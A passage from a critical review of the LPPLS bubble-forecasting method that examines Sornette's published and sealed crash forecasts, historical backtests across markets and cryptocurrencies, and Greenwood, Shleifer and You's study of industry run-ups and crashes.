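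Gold then rose far faster than forecast. MercoPress' *Gold's 10% decline in 2026 raises questions for global currency* (2026) reports that gold gained more than 60% in 2025, its best year since 1979, and reached a record of nearly $5,600 in late January 2026. International Business Times' *Gold Prices Collapse 37% From Record High* (2026) reports that it briefly fell below $3,500 on 25 November, about 37% below the record.

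The peak came three years and eight months before the published critical time, or about six years before the corrected one. The JLS model allows for early crashes, and gaps of more than a year should be common in it, but a date that can be wrong by that much is of little practical use.

Grobys's published parameters imply a gold price of about $2,900 at the end of January 2026, roughly half the actual peak, and about $3,300 in late November. With the corrected calendar, the figures are about $2,500 and $3,000. The price therefore rose to roughly twice the fitted curve and then fell most of the way back, remaining slightly above the curve even after losing 37%. The forecast path included neither the surge nor the crash. A supporter could say that the long bubble is still on course for 2029, while a critic could say that the curve missed the gold market's most dramatic episode in decades.

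The fall also has ordinary explanations. *Gold price follows the dollar in the short-term* (Hoffman, 2026) reports an analysis by the precious-metals company Heraeus. Between the January record and mid-November, the dollar index rose from 96.3 to 103.2, and the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 1.89% to 2.83%. Gold pays no interest, so higher yields make it less attractive. This year, a 1% rise in the dollar typically coincided with a fall of a little over 2% in gold, so the dollar's 7% rise would account for perhaps 15 percentage points of the 33.5% that gold had lost by then. The UBS strategist Joni Teves adds that investors may sell gold to cover losses elsewhere (Hoffman, 2026, *Gold’s ‘disappointing year’ prompts UBS to cut year-end price forecast to $4,250/oz*).

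Neither explanation rules out a bubble. The gold price had not responded to rising yields from 2022 to 2025. Heraeus attributes this mainly to central bank purchases, but one would expect the same if people were buying because the price was going up.

### The forecasts nobody sees

In a two-sentence summary of the record in *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) writes that the framework has "achieved real-world validation", and cites the warnings before the 2006 peak in American housing and before major corrections in Chinese shares. The table supports the housing claim well. It supports the claim about Chinese shares for 2009, but for 2007 only as a warning of danger. The summary mentions no failures, although Sornette had co-signed the admission about 2002. One would not expect a full audit in a short essay based on a lecture, but a reader who relied on it would conclude that every forecast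 had succeeded.

The same problem affects the table. Nobody outside the group knows how many forecasts it made and never published. The 1995 forecast is public only because a client lost patience with reports of success. If each forecast has a 20% chance of coming true by luck, as the option prices implied in 1997, someone who makes ten independent forecasts has an 89% chance of at least one success and a 32% chance of three or more. If the failures stay private, readers cannot tell this person from a skilled forecaster. Critics' reports are also selective, since a fund that lost a bet has more reason to write about it than a fund that never bet.

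Forecasts are also more likely to succeed by luck when success is loosely defined. For Shanghai in 2009, a scorer could date the end of the bubble to the steep drop on 29 July or to the peak on 4 August, and compare either date with the narrow range, the broad range or the unpublished update. Three of those six comparisons are hits. In other cases, the scorer can choose between a peak in prices and a slowdown in growth, between Shanghai and Hong Kong, or between dollars and pounds.

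The 2005 housing forecast and the 2009 Shanghai forecast each publicly named a market and a time, and large falls followed. They are some evidence for the method, but how much depends on how many similar forecasts failed, which a list of memorable cases doesn't show. Jiang and colleagues themselves call for more real-time tests and for rigorous ways to judge short lists of successes and failures. Later in 2009, the group began sealing its forecasts in advance so that it could not quietly drop the ones that went wrong.

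## What did the sealed forecasts of the Financial Bubble Experiment show?

Sornette's Financial Crisis Observatory at ETH Zurich launched the Financial Bubble Experiment on 2 November 2009. In three rounds over the next year, the researchers announced 38 bubbles without naming the assets, and opened each set of forecasts about six months later. For 33 of the bubbles, they also gave a range of dates within which each would end.

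### How the sealing worked

When the researchers were confident in a forecast, they wrote it in a document that they kept private. They then ran the file through a hash algorithm, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of letters and numbers. One of the algorithms they used, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can recover the text from the string.

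The group posted these digital fingerprints on arXiv, a public server for research papers that dates every version and keeps the old ones. It then released the documents on a day announced in advance, so anyone could recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the posted ones.

A forecaster who does this cannot back-date a forecast or edit it afterwards. It is also hard to leave out a failed forecast, because the number of forecasts is public from the start. The group promised to reveal all of them and said it was running no similar experiment elsewhere. It also sealed the forecasts to avoid legal liability and to keep people from speculating on them.

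The group first made its fingerprints with MD5, an algorithm with a known weakness. Someone could cheat by preparing two different documents with the same fingerprint and later revealing whichever one had come true. Four days after the launch, the group added fingerprints from stronger algorithms.

Sornette and colleagues sealed their forecasts without precisely defining what would count as success. They acknowledged that they should ideally have done so in advance, but left the question for later. They also conceded that "better than chance", their standard for dating the end of a bubble, "remains to be quantified".

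Each range of dates comes from the spread of critical times across many fits. The 90% window runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the 60% window runs from the 20th to the 80th.

### Four assets in the first round

The group opened its first forecasts on 3 May 2010. They covered Brazil's main share index (the IBOVESPA), gold, a Merrill Lynch index of European corporate bonds, and cotton futures.

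All the forecasts can be scored by the same rule. A forecast is a hit if the largest price fall between the forecast and the opening of the documents was at least 5% and began inside the 90% window.

| Asset | 90% window | Largest fall after the forecast | The group's verdict | Hit by the plain rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBOVESPA | 19 Oct–17 Dec 2009 | 11% in 30 days | Success | No |
| Gold | 13 Oct 2009–7 Sep 2010 | 13% in 68 days | Success | Yes |
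| Corporate bonds | 11 Oct 2009–9 Feb 2010 | 0.7% in 13 days | Bubble ended just before the forecast | No |
| Cotton | 5 Dec 2009–9 Apr 2010 | 12% in 32 days | Partial success or failure | Yes |

The plain rule gives two hits out of four. The group's own verdicts also give two clear successes, but a different two.

Assessments of the Brazil forecast disagree. The index began to fall about two weeks after the 90% window closed. Sornette and colleagues still count the forecast as a success because the index had stopped climbing and moved onto a noisy plateau, which is a change of regime under their definition. The share of the previous 90 days on which the index rose peaked at 65% in the middle of the window, then dropped back to about 50%. Their estimate of the growth rate also fell to nearly zero inside the window.

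The growth estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. The group calculated it from prices up to 60 or 90 days on either side of each date, so the fall in early 2010 pulled down the estimates for late November and December. The researchers also picked assets that had been rising unusually fast, and such assets tend to slow down afterwards whether or not there was a bubble. To show that the slowdown was evidence of a bubble, they would have needed to compare these assets with other fast risers that the model had not picked out.

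Gold's fall began inside both windows. But the 90% window was almost 11 months long and ran four months past the opening of the documents, so a fall at any time during the experiment would have counted. The window's length is also odd, since the group's stated method kept only critical times within six months of the last price. Gold later passed its December 2009 peak of about $1,200 an ounce and was at $1,359 at the end of October 2010 (Greenberg, 2010, *October in Figures*).

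The bond index had grown at 20% a year until August or September 2009 and then at 9.1%. Sornette and colleagues conclude that a bubble had existed but had ended before they made the forecast. The evidence for a bond bubble had been weak from the start, since only 11 of the 619 stretches of bond data they tested (about 2%) gave an acceptable fit, compared with 33% for Brazil and 28% for gold. They write that they would not have chosen the bonds if they had used a newer measure, the "bubble index". They may be right, but they developed this measure while the experiment was running, so only new forecasts could test it.

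Cotton fell 12% inside its forecast window and then rose steeply. The fall was no larger than others in the previous year, and the group's bubble index indicated that the bubble was still growing. The researchers suggested that they had caught a "baby" bubble that would grow into a larger one. This is possible, but the same explanation could excuse almost any forecast that put the peak too early.

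Of the three assets that fell substantially, two began to fall within their forecast windows, about as many as would be expected by chance. If a fall is equally likely to begin on any day of the period, its chance of beginning in the window equals the share of the period that the window covers. That share was 27% for Brazil, 100% for gold and 86% for cotton, which adds up to 2.1 expected hits.

Sornette and colleagues were more confident in ETH Zurich's press release than in the paper. In the release, they reported a change of regime in all four assets, either within the window or shortly before it, although the paper reported no clear change in cotton. Sornette said that if the group could prove it was right, "the textbooks will have to be rewritten". The Basel economist Silvio Borner agreed that the standard models had failed in the financial crisis but called Sornette's claim "quite daring",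 according to Swissinfo's *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles*.

### Seven assets in the second round

The second set of forecasts, dated 12 May 2010, listed seven bubbles. Four of them had dates attached, but cotton, gold and oil, all priced in Swiss francs, did not.

| Asset | 60% window (2010) | 90% window (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium, in Swiss francs | 5 June–5 July | 16 May–22 July |
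| Platinum, in Swiss francs | 2 June–4 August | 23 May–16 September |
| NASDAQ share index | 5 July–12 August | 28 May–19 August |
| US real estate shares | 18 May–16 July | 13 May–22 August |

The timing of the seal is a problem because the group uploaded the fingerprint to arXiv on 31 May, 19 days after the date on the forecasts. By then all four 90% windows had opened, and shares and industrial precious metals had dropped sharply during May. The group may have posted the fingerprint earlier on its own website, but it used arXiv to get a date that did not depend on the group.

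The outcomes are also harder to find than those of the first round. Sornette and colleagues added the names and windows to the archived paper in November 2010, but referred readers to the Observatory's website for the analysis of what happened.

The NASDAQ forecast is easy to check without that analysis. The index had peaked at about 2,530 in late April, before the forecast. Its largest fall over the following months, about 14%, ran from 12 May to early July, starting 16 days before the 90% window opened. The forecast was therefore a miss by the plain rule, though a lenient scorer could point out that much of the fall took place inside the window. According to Greenberg, the NASDAQ finished October at 2,507, less than 1% below its April peak.

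Palladium also recovered, ending 2010 up about 90% in dollars, according to the blog post *Palladium, silver and copper may be in far more of a bubble* (2011). In November the group again named palladium, cotton and two NASDAQ indexes as bubbles. Either new bubbles had formed within a few months, or the summer windows had at best coincided with interruptions in longer rises.

### Twenty-seven assets in the third round

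The group sealed its largest set of forecasts on 11 November 2010, using prices up to the day before, and opened it on 2 May 2011. The set included 27 bubbles, with time windows for 25 of them: 13 indexes, five companies, six commodities and the Australian dollar.

This time Sornette and colleagues published scores of 1, 0 or −1, which they describe as "somewhat subjective". They gave 24 of the 27 assets a 1 for the diagnosis of a bubble. For the dating, they gave 15 of the 25 windows a 1, five a 0 and three (Taiwanese shares, Starbucks and United Rentals) a −1. The scores for copper and sugar are unclear. Even if both were 1, the success rate would be 68%, well below the 90% expected of the wider windows.

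Fifteen hits out of 25 is still well above chance. Half of the 90% windows were no longer than seven weeks, and the average window covered about 26% of the time between the forecast and the opening of the documents. Randomly timed corrections would therefore produce six or seven hits out of 25. If the forecasts were independent, the probability of getting 15 or more by luck would be less than one in 3,000.

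But the forecasts were far from independent. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data. On 13 November, 24 of the 25 forecast windows were open, and after 15 January only two were. A market-wide fall would therefore make nearly all the forecasts look right if it came in mid-November and wrong if it came in February. This makes the 15 successes only slightly stronger evidence than one correct forecast that markets were about to drop.

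Even that forecast was not made entirely in advance, because twenty-three of the windows had opened by the last day of data, and a correction "within three days" of that day could have started before it.

The scores also depend on counting the November correction as the end of a bubble. The FTSE 100 and NASDAQ-100 share indexes both dipped in November, recovered and went on to new highs. Their largest falls before May 2011, about 8% each, began in February, after their windows had closed. The group gave both forecasts a 1, but they count as misses under the plain rule. Cotton also got a 1. Its price fell steeply in mid-November, within a few days of the group's prediction, but by March it had passed $2 a pound, far above its November peak of about $1.50. Silver got a 0 for dating, although its price in Swiss francs rose by roughly half between the end of its window and late April.

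Other forecasts did better. India's Sensex lost about 16% between November and February, and Hong Kong's Hang Seng lost about 10% between November and March. Both declines began inside the forecast windows, and an investor who had sold on the forecast date would have avoided them.

### The hit rate

The plain rule requires data on price falls, which the published papers include only for the first round. Together with the five share indexes just discussed, that round gives eight forecasts on assets that fell by at least 5%.

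| | Hits out of eight |
|---|---|
| Actual hits (gold, cotton, Sensex, Hang Seng) | 4 |
| Expected if the 90% windows were accurate | 7.2 |
| Expected if the falls came at random times | 3.5 |

This is a rough count. The five indexes are well known and their histories are easy to check, but they are not a random sample of the remaining 29 dated forecasts, and they tend to move together. The rule used here is also stricter than the group's, under which a plateau can count as a success. Still, the count is hard to reconcile with a 90% success rate. In their 2011 reply to critics, Sornette and colleagues defend their way of fitting the model partly by saying that its probabilistic predictions are "in general consistent". The sealed windows are the most direct test of that statement, and the results that can be checked do not support it.

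The experiment had too few independent forecasts to show whether the windows beat chance. With 20 independent forecasts, accurate 90% windows would produce at least 15 hits about 99% of the time, while windows that worked only half the time would do so about 2% of the time. The experiment's 33 dated forecasts would therefore have been plenty if they had been spread over many years and unrelated markets, but the group made them all within about a year, during a recovery in which shares and commodities rose and fell together.

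The experiment looked for moderate bubbles and did not test the method on a great crash. Sornette and colleagues explain that events like those of 1987, 2000 and 2008 come once or twice a decade at most, so collecting enough of them would take too long relative to an academic career. Choosing moderate bubbles was sensible, but moderate corrections are common, which makes a forecast more likely to coincide with one.

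The method also changed during the experiment. Between the first two rounds, the group shortened the longest stretch of data from 1,500 days to 1,092 and the shortest from 110 to 91. In the first round, the group chose assets partly by individual expert judgement and planned to automate the choice. A fingerprint guards against later changes to a forecast but not to the procedure behind it, so the three rounds do not test one fixed method.

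A control group would have helped more than a larger number of forecasts. For each asset they named, the researchers could have sealed the name of another that had risen just as much without fitting the curve. If the named assets then fell sooner or further than their partners, the shape of the price path would explain the difference. Without such a comparison, a fall in most markets in November 2010 counts as evidence for the method even if unnamed assets fell just as far.

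### The Observatory's open reports

The Observatory later greatly expanded its monitoring. By 2014, according to Sornette and Cauwels, it was tracking more than 25,000 price series a day, and they had published a report on positive and negative bubbles around the world. It also issued monthly reports, which need no fingerprint because they are public from the day they appear.

Some of the Observatory's warnings were impressive. The National describes a note warning that the S&P 500's 8.3% gain in four weeks was unsustainable and that the index "will soon correct". The market began to fall within hours. But the quoted warning gives no range of dates, and a newspaper has little reason to report a warning when no fall follows.

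According to *Forecasting Financial Crashes*, which applies the LPPLS model to 15 years of prices for five national share indexes, the monthly reports predicted "many" of the bubble events. That claim does not cover false alarms, which could be numerous with 25,000 series. If 0.2% of ordinary price histories were mistaken for bubbles, there would be 50 false alarms at any one time, and at 2% there would be 500.

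Nobody appears to have published an independent score of all the monthly reports. Scoring them is feasible because each report has a date and names its assets. A scorer could fix a rule before opening the reports, such as a fall of at least 10% within three months, and compare the named assets with others that had risen as much over the previous year.

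## How well does the indicator do over many markets and years?

Historical tests can provide the count of false alarms missing from the Observatory's reports. A researcher runs the method over decades of past prices and scores every alarm, including those with no crash afterward. The drawback is that the researcher already knows when the crashes happened.

### Scoring alarms

Before the test, the researcher has to decide what counts as an event, what reading sets off an alarm and how long an alarm lasts. An event during an alarm is a hit, and an event at any other time is a miss. An alarm without an event is a false alarm.

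Suppose there are four crashes in 20 years, and two methods each detect three of them. Every alarm lasts three months.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes detected | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Alarms | 8 | 60 |
| False alarms | 5 | 57 |
| Time under alarm | 10% | 75% |
| Chance that random alarms detect at least 3 | 0.4% | 74% |

Both methods could detect the same crashes. But method B's alarm is on three-quarters of the time, so alarms on random dates covering as much time would catch as many crashes on average.

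An error diagram shows this difference by plotting the share of events missed (vertical axis) against the share of time under alarm (horizontal axis). Both methods miss 25% of the crashes, but A is under alarm 10% of the time and B 75%. A method that never gives an alarm is in the top left corner, and one that always does is in the bottom right. Random alarms fall on the straight line between these corners, because covering 30% of the time catches about 30% of the events. A useful method lies well below this line.

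Each alarm threshold gives one point on the curve. With a lower threshold, the method misses fewer events but spends more time under alarm. Yan and colleagues plot the whole curve so that readers can decide how much a missed event matters compared with a false alarm.

*When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* credits an early warning only if the false-alarm rate on calm data is also low. On artificial data with a real log-periodic pattern, its fits estimated the critical time to within about six time steps, 400 steps in advance. The method can therefore estimate the critical time when the pattern is real, but the harder problem in markets is telling whether it is.

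### A century of the Dow Jones

In *Predictability of large future changes in major financial indices*, Sornette and Zhou fitted the curve at nine window lengths for each of 27,428 trading days between February 1902 and March 2003. They trained a pattern-recognition program on the run-ups to the crashes of 1929, 1987 and 1998. The program then picked out eight other significant drops or changes of regime.

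They describe these eight as detected in advance, but most of the test period came before two of the three crashes used to train the program. An investor in 1960 could not have used one trained on the crashes of 1987 and 1998.

Their paper also shows why rare events are hard to predict. Shortly before the three crashes, 40% of days had fits that met the strict damping condition, under which the crash hazard rate never turns negative. Only 6% of all other days did, but there were far more of them. If "shortly before" means the last 140 trading days, about 170 pre-crash days met the condition, compared with about 1,620 other days. So only about one in eleven of the days that met it came shortly before one of the three crashes. Some of the rest preceded other falls, and the full program combines several conditions, so its alarms should be more accurate than this.

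### Rebounds in the S&P 500

Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Market Rebounds in Financial Markets*, looked for the ends of negative bubbles. They defined a rebound as a day with the lowest price in the 200 days before and after it. They trained their method on the S&P 500 from 1950 to 1974, which had ten rebounds, and tested it on the index from 1975 to 2009, which had nine.

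They built an alarm index as follows:

1. Fit the curve to 11,662 windows of 110 to 1,500 days.
2. Take the 4,591 fits from before 1975, and separate those with a critical time within ten days of a rebound from the rest.
3. Find the parameter values that are more common in the fits near rebounds, separately for 14 groups of window lengths.
4. For each day, collect the fits with a critical time near that day, and check for each parameter whether most of them have rebound-like values.
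5. Record every combination of up to three of these answers. Call a combination rebound-like if it appeared on more than 10 days near rebounds and on fewer than 200 other days in the training period.
6. Divide the number of rebound-like combinations on each day by the total number of combinations that the training classified either way.

The result ranges from 0 to 1. It requires training on past events, unlike the confidence indicator, which is the share of windows with a qualified fit.

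The program also has a lot of freedom to fit the only ten rebounds it had to learn from. Six quantities in 14 groups give up to 84 parameters, which allow about 2.6 million combinations of answers. A combination could even qualify because of a single rebound, since each rebound contributes 21 nearby days and 11 are enough. The program can therefore easily fit accidents of the training period, which rarely help with new data, so good results after 1975 would be real evidence that the method works.

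Yan and colleagues report that the index did much better than chance after 1975. They name false alarms in 1977, 1998 and 2006, and two missed rebounds, in 1990 and March 2009. If those are the only misses, the index detected seven of nine rebounds. They suggest that prices before the 1990 rebound probably did not follow the model. That is reasonable, since a market can rebound for other reasons. The miss in March 2009 is more damaging because that rebound ended the deepest fall in the sample.

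The index gave a strong signal in late November 2008. Yan and colleagues calculated from its record since 1975 that a reading this high meant a 4.4% chance of a rebound. About 1.5% of all days in the test period were within ten days of one of the nine rebounds, so a rebound was perhaps three times as likely as usual, but still very unlikely. When they required the price to be the lowest within only 100 days on either side, the probability rose to 60%. The market had reached a temporary low in November before falling to a lower one in March, which made the signal a false alarm under the stricter definition but close to a success under the looser one.

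The error diagrams also make the method look slightly better than it is. Yan and colleagues mark a point each time a lower threshold catches another rebound, which is the most favourable moment to measure. With nine rebounds, random alarms would on average have covered 50% of the time when they caught the fifth, with 44% of the rebounds still missed. Even random alarms therefore produce points a little below the line. Yan and colleagues judge the diagrams by their shape and give no significance level for them. They do give one for a trading rule based on the index, and that rule beat about 94% of random rules.

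They also disclosed that they varied the cut-offs in step 5 "to optimize the back tests and predictions", which could have tuned the index to the test data. But the cut-offs they feature did not give the best results, and a wide range of others worked about as well.

### Ten stock markets

Yan, Rebib and colleagues (2011), in *Detection of Crashes and Rebounds in Major Equity Markets*, extended the test to crashes and to ten share indexes from America, Europe, Asia and Australia. They trained the indicator on prices up to spring 1999 and tested it on the next ten to eleven years. The training period ranged from 49 years for the S&P 500 to just over eight for the Swiss and German indexes.

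In this test, a day is called a crash if its price is the highest in the 100 days before and after it. No minimum fall is required, so a market that peaks and then drifts 3% lower over a few months counts as a crash. Japan's Nikkei index had seven such crashes in just over 11 years. The test therefore shows whether the indicator can find market peaks. That is useful, but investors care mostly about the few peaks that come before large losses.

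The error diagrams cover three of the ten markets: smaller American companies, Switzerland and Japan. Yan and colleagues find that the alarms did much better than random ones in all three. These are also among the seven markets where a related trading rule beat the market. Three markets picked at random would all be among those seven 29% of the time, so this is weak evidence of selective reporting, but the diagrams for France, Germany and Australia would have been more informative.

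An index can do well on the diagram even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose it caught four of the seven Nikkei crashes with alarms covering 20% of the 4,141 test days. Random alarms would do that well only about 3% of the time. But 20% of the test days equals about 20 alarms of 41 days, the length Yan and colleagues used, and at least 16 of those would be false.

Ten markets also provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would, because most large stock markets peaked around 2000 and again in 2007, and bottomed around 2003 and 2009. An index that detected these few global turning points would succeed in almost every market.

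### Studies of known bubbles

Many studies start with a bubble or a crash and test whether the model fits it. In *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets*, for example, Johansen and Sornette sorted large drawdowns into endogenous crashes and responses to outside events. No crash can count as a miss under this classification, because they attribute any large fall without the pattern to an outside shock. They also leave out every case in which the pattern appeared and no large fall followed.

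Gustavsson, Levén and Sjögren (2016), in *The timing of the popping*, complain that earlier studies presented only successful predictions. They tested the model on a selection of historical bubbles and found that prices seemed to oscillate around faster-than-exponential growth. Most of the predicted end dates were accurate, but they depended heavily on when the forecast was made. This is a serious limitation for forecasters, because if the predicted date keeps changing, they can't tell until afterwards which date to trust.

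They propose treating the predicted date as the start of a period in which prices are especially sensitive to bad news. This interpretation fits the theory, in which a small shock can make an unstable market crash. It also makes the forecast harder to refute, because bad news always comes eventually. A fair test would compare how markets react to similar news inside and outside these periods.

Shu and Zhu's study of China's CSI 300 comes closer to a full test. They calculated the confidence indicator for 638 dates from March 2005 to April 2018. They did not report how many signals were false alarms, but they described the signals in enough detail for a rough count.

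| Cluster of positive-bubble signals | What followed |
|---|---|
| January–October 2007 | Peak on 16 October 2007, then a fall of more than 70% |
| March–August 2009 | Peak in early August, then a fall of more than 25% that month |
| November 2014–January 2015 | A pause, then a further steep rise |
| April–June 2015 | Peak on 12 June, then a fall of more than 42% |
| October–November 2016 | No major crash |
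| September 2017 | No major crash by the end of the study |

If each cluster counts as a continuous alarm, the alarms cover about 22 of 157 months (14%) and include the run-ups to all three major peaks. Random alarms would catch all three only about 0.3% of the time. However, Shu and Zhu took their filters from earlier studies of the same three bubbles. Major peaks also come after large price rises, so a simple rule based on past gains might have worked too.

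Many of the warnings were early. The index more than doubled between the warning in January 2007 and its peak that October, and it roughly doubled between the warning in November 2014 and June 2015. Shu and Zhu count the pause in January 2015 as the change of regime that the model predicts. Whether the September 2017 signal counts as correct also depends on how much time is allowed for a fall, since the index lost about a quarter of its value in 2018.

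Shu and Zhu's estimates of when the bubbles would end are less impressive than they look. For 2015, the middle 60% of critical times fell between 10 June and 22 July, which includes the peak on 12 June. But they combined fits to data ending between 22 April and 11 June, the day before the peak. Each fit's critical time has to come after the last date in its data, so stopping the data just before a known peak pushes the estimates towards that peak. A forecaster in April would have had only the earliest of these fits.

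Hindsight matters even more in *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets*, which tested the model on the Tehran stock exchange. Sanctions keep most foreign investors out of Iran's market, so a bubble there is unlikely to be a side effect of a boom elsewhere. The study examines two bubbles, which ended in 2020 and 2023. For the first, it shows fits to four windows that all end on 9 August 2020, the known date of the crash. The critical times fall 25 to 44 days later, and the study's preferred window gives the latest date.

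The theory predicts that fitted critical times will tend to be late. But a method that always put the end of the bubble about a month after the last price would have done equally well here. For the second bubble, the critical times are between 16 and 22 May 2023, while the study dates the crash to May in one place and July in another. The study shows that the curve can describe two booms in a closed market, where the government was also urging people to buy shares and inflation was high, but it does not test whether the curve can warn of a crash.

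### Cryptocurrencies

Bitcoin pays no dividend or interest, so the usual formula for fundamental value cannot be applied to it. A method that uses only prices is therefore a natural fit for cryptocurrencies. But a bubble diagnosis is also harder to check, because there are no later profits to show whether the price was justified.

*Are cryptocurrencies real financial bubbles?* (Bianchetti, Ricci and Scaringi, 2017) applies the LPPLS model to Bitcoin and Ether from December 2016 to mid-January 2018. It fits the model in three ways and compares the results with the explosive-root test of Phillips, Shi and Yu (PSY), which looks for growth too fast for a random walk.

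| Asset | Average LPPLS critical times | PSY's main bubble periods |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 11–14 December 2017; 23 January 2018 | May 2017 to the end of the data |
| Ether | 12–15 June 2017; 12 January 2018 | February–July 2017; December 2017 to the end of the data |

The LPPLS dates are close to several sharp falls. Bitcoin lost about 30% in the second half of December, and Ether fell on 12 June and again in mid-January. PSY also detected bubbles, but its signal for Bitcoin lasted more than eight months, during which the price multiplied many times over. LPPLS seems to have dated the end more precisely.

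The dates in the table are the critical times, not the days when an analyst would have seen the warnings. The study does not report how early each signal came, and its first version appeared on 23 December 2017, about a week after Bitcoin's peak. The windows were also short for fitting a seven-parameter curve, at roughly 50 to 70 observations, and Bianchetti and colleagues do not explain why the longest window was 72 observations for Bitcoin and 69 for Ether.

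Bitcoin also fell by 28% in two weeks in September 2017, and the LPPLS model gave no signal. Bianchetti and colleagues do not count this as a failure because they attribute the fall to Chinese restrictions on the sale of new digital coins. But they also connect the later falls, which they count as successes, with news of restrictions in China and South Korea, and by the same reasoning this should cast doubt on those successes.

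MacDonell applied the model to Bitcoin's crash of December 2013 and reported a successful forecast, but the paper dates from 2014, after the crash. Together, these cases show that the curve fits some cryptocurrency booms well. They include too few events and too few quiet periods to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### Forecasting volatility

An indicator could be useful even if it cannot predict when a crash will happen. In *Stock market bubbles and the realized volatility of oil price returns*, Gupta, Nielsen and Pierdzioch (2023) asked whether bubbles in G7 stock markets help forecast how much the oil price will fluctuate. They used monthly data from 1973 to 2020 and 42 indicators, covering positive and negative bubbles on three time scales in each country. They used regressions that shrink the influence of less useful predictors, to avoid fitting noise with so many of them.

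Adding the indicators to the oil market's own past volatility and measures of oil supply and demand improved forecasts of oil volatility at short to intermediate horizons. Gupta and colleagues tested the forecasts out of sample, on months they had not used to estimate the regression. This is good evidence that the indicators contain information, though not necessarily about bubbles. Volatility tends to persist and spread between markets, so a simple measure of recent stock market volatility might have helped just as much. Gupta and colleagues also calculated the indicators from the ratio of dividends to share prices, while the standard method uses prices alone.

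Demirer, Demos and colleagues (2019), in *On the Predictability of Stock Market Bubbles*, looked for market data that predict the indicators' readings. According to Shu and Zhu, they found that short selling (selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall) and liquidity (the ease of trading) were important. This may help explain how bubbles develop, but it cannot show whether the indicators are right, because the study treats their readings as the outcome to be explained.

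### The strictest tests

In a convincing test, researchers who did not develop the method would fix its settings before using the test data and would count the false alarms. None of these studies meets all three conditions.

| Study | From Sornette's group? | Settings fixed before the test data? | False alarms counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and Zhou, Dow Jones | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yan and colleagues, rebounds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
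| Yan and colleagues, ten markets | Yes | Yes | Yes, with diagrams for three markets |
| Johansen and Sornette, large falls | Yes | No | No |
| *The timing of the popping* | No | No, bubbles chosen afterwards | No |
| Shu and Zhu, CSI 300 | No | No, filters based on the same bubbles | No |
| *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* | No | No | No |
| Bianchetti and colleagues, cryptocurrencies | No | Partly, filters based on older bubbles | No |
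| Gupta and colleagues, oil volatility | No, but Gupta has published with Sornette | Partly | Not applicable |

Only the two tests by Yan and colleagues meet the first two conditions, and their method was "fixed" only in a qualified sense. The program learned only from earlier prices, but its designers, working in 2010, already knew about the crashes of 1987, 2000 and 2008.

These two tests suggest that LPPLS fits contain some information about when markets turn. They don't show that the method predicts large crashes, because neither sets a minimum size for an event. Both tests also used a trained alarm index, whereas the Observatory and most recent studies use the confidence indicator, which has not passed a comparable test.

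An independent researcher could now supply the missing evidence with little effort. The training rules for the alarm index have been public since 2010, and there are now about 16 years of later prices that its designers could not have seen. Running the index on those prices with its settings unchanged and publishing the error diagrams for all ten markets would be a much stronger test than another study of a famous bubble.

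## Does acceleration predict crashes when no singularity is fitted?

A price can accelerate and then crash without following the LPPLS curve. Researchers can therefore test, without estimating a critical time, whether acceleration predicts crashes. A positive result would support the idea behind the method even if the formula added no predictive power.

### Fama's challenge

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", so a rise followed by a fall counts only if the fall was predictable at the time. In 2016 he said of attempts to predict such falls, "All the tests people have done trying to do that don't work."

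His main argument is that shares do not, on average, earn unusually low returns after soaring. Famous bubbles look predictable in retrospect because historians write about the booms that collapsed and forget the ones that continued.

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) collected every large rise in an American industry's share prices, whether or not a crash followed.

### Forty run-ups and 21 crashes

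They sorted American shares into 48 industries and searched the years from 1928 to 2012 for run-ups. An industry with at least ten companies qualified if

- its shares had returned at least 100% over two years;
- they had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points over the same two years;
- they had returned at least 50% over five years, which excludes recoveries from an earlier slump.

They recorded the first month in which an industry met these conditions and then ignored that industry for two years, so that they would not count one boom several times. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the two years after the run-up.

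"Bubbles for Fama" found 40 industry run-ups. On average, the industries gained another 7% in the next year and nothing over two years, about the same as the market, so Fama was right about average returns. But 21 of the run-ups (53%) ended in a crash, compared with 14% of all two-year periods.

These two results are compatible because the industries that crashed lost 42% over two years and the others gained 46%, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

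Crashes were also more common after larger run-ups. The table shows the same count with different minimum rises and adds a second sample of industry sectors outside the United States from 1987 to 2012.

| Minimum rise over two years | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups abroad | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
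| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any two-year period | – | 14% | – | 24% |

Volatile industries crash more often, but volatility explains only a small part of the pattern. The chance of another boom did not rise along with the chance of a crash. In the United States, 20% of industries beat the safe interest rate by at least 40% over the two years after a 50% run-up, compared with 13% after a 150% run-up.

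The percentages are less certain than the number of run-ups suggests. The 21 American crashes belong to about eight market episodes, and five of the crashes are from 1999 and 2000. Even if the 15 largest run-ups were independent, the true crash rate could be from 52% to 96%.

Most crashes also happen without a preceding run-up. The American data cover the equivalent of about 2,060 separate two-year periods. At a 14% crash rate, roughly 290 of those would include a crash, but only 21 crashes followed a run-up. A large rise is a useful warning, but the absence of one is weak evidence that prices won't crash.

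The signal also came early. When a crash did come, prices peaked an average of six months after the run-up met the conditions, and rose another 30% before the peak. Computer hardware shares met the conditions in March 1999, more than doubled over the next 17 months, and by March 2001 were 32% below their March 1999 level.

### What acceleration adds

A price that doubles in two years may have grown at a steady 41% a year, with no acceleration at all. To capture the shape of the rise as well as its size, Greenwood and colleagues introduced a simple measure:

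acceleration = return over two years − return over the first of those years.

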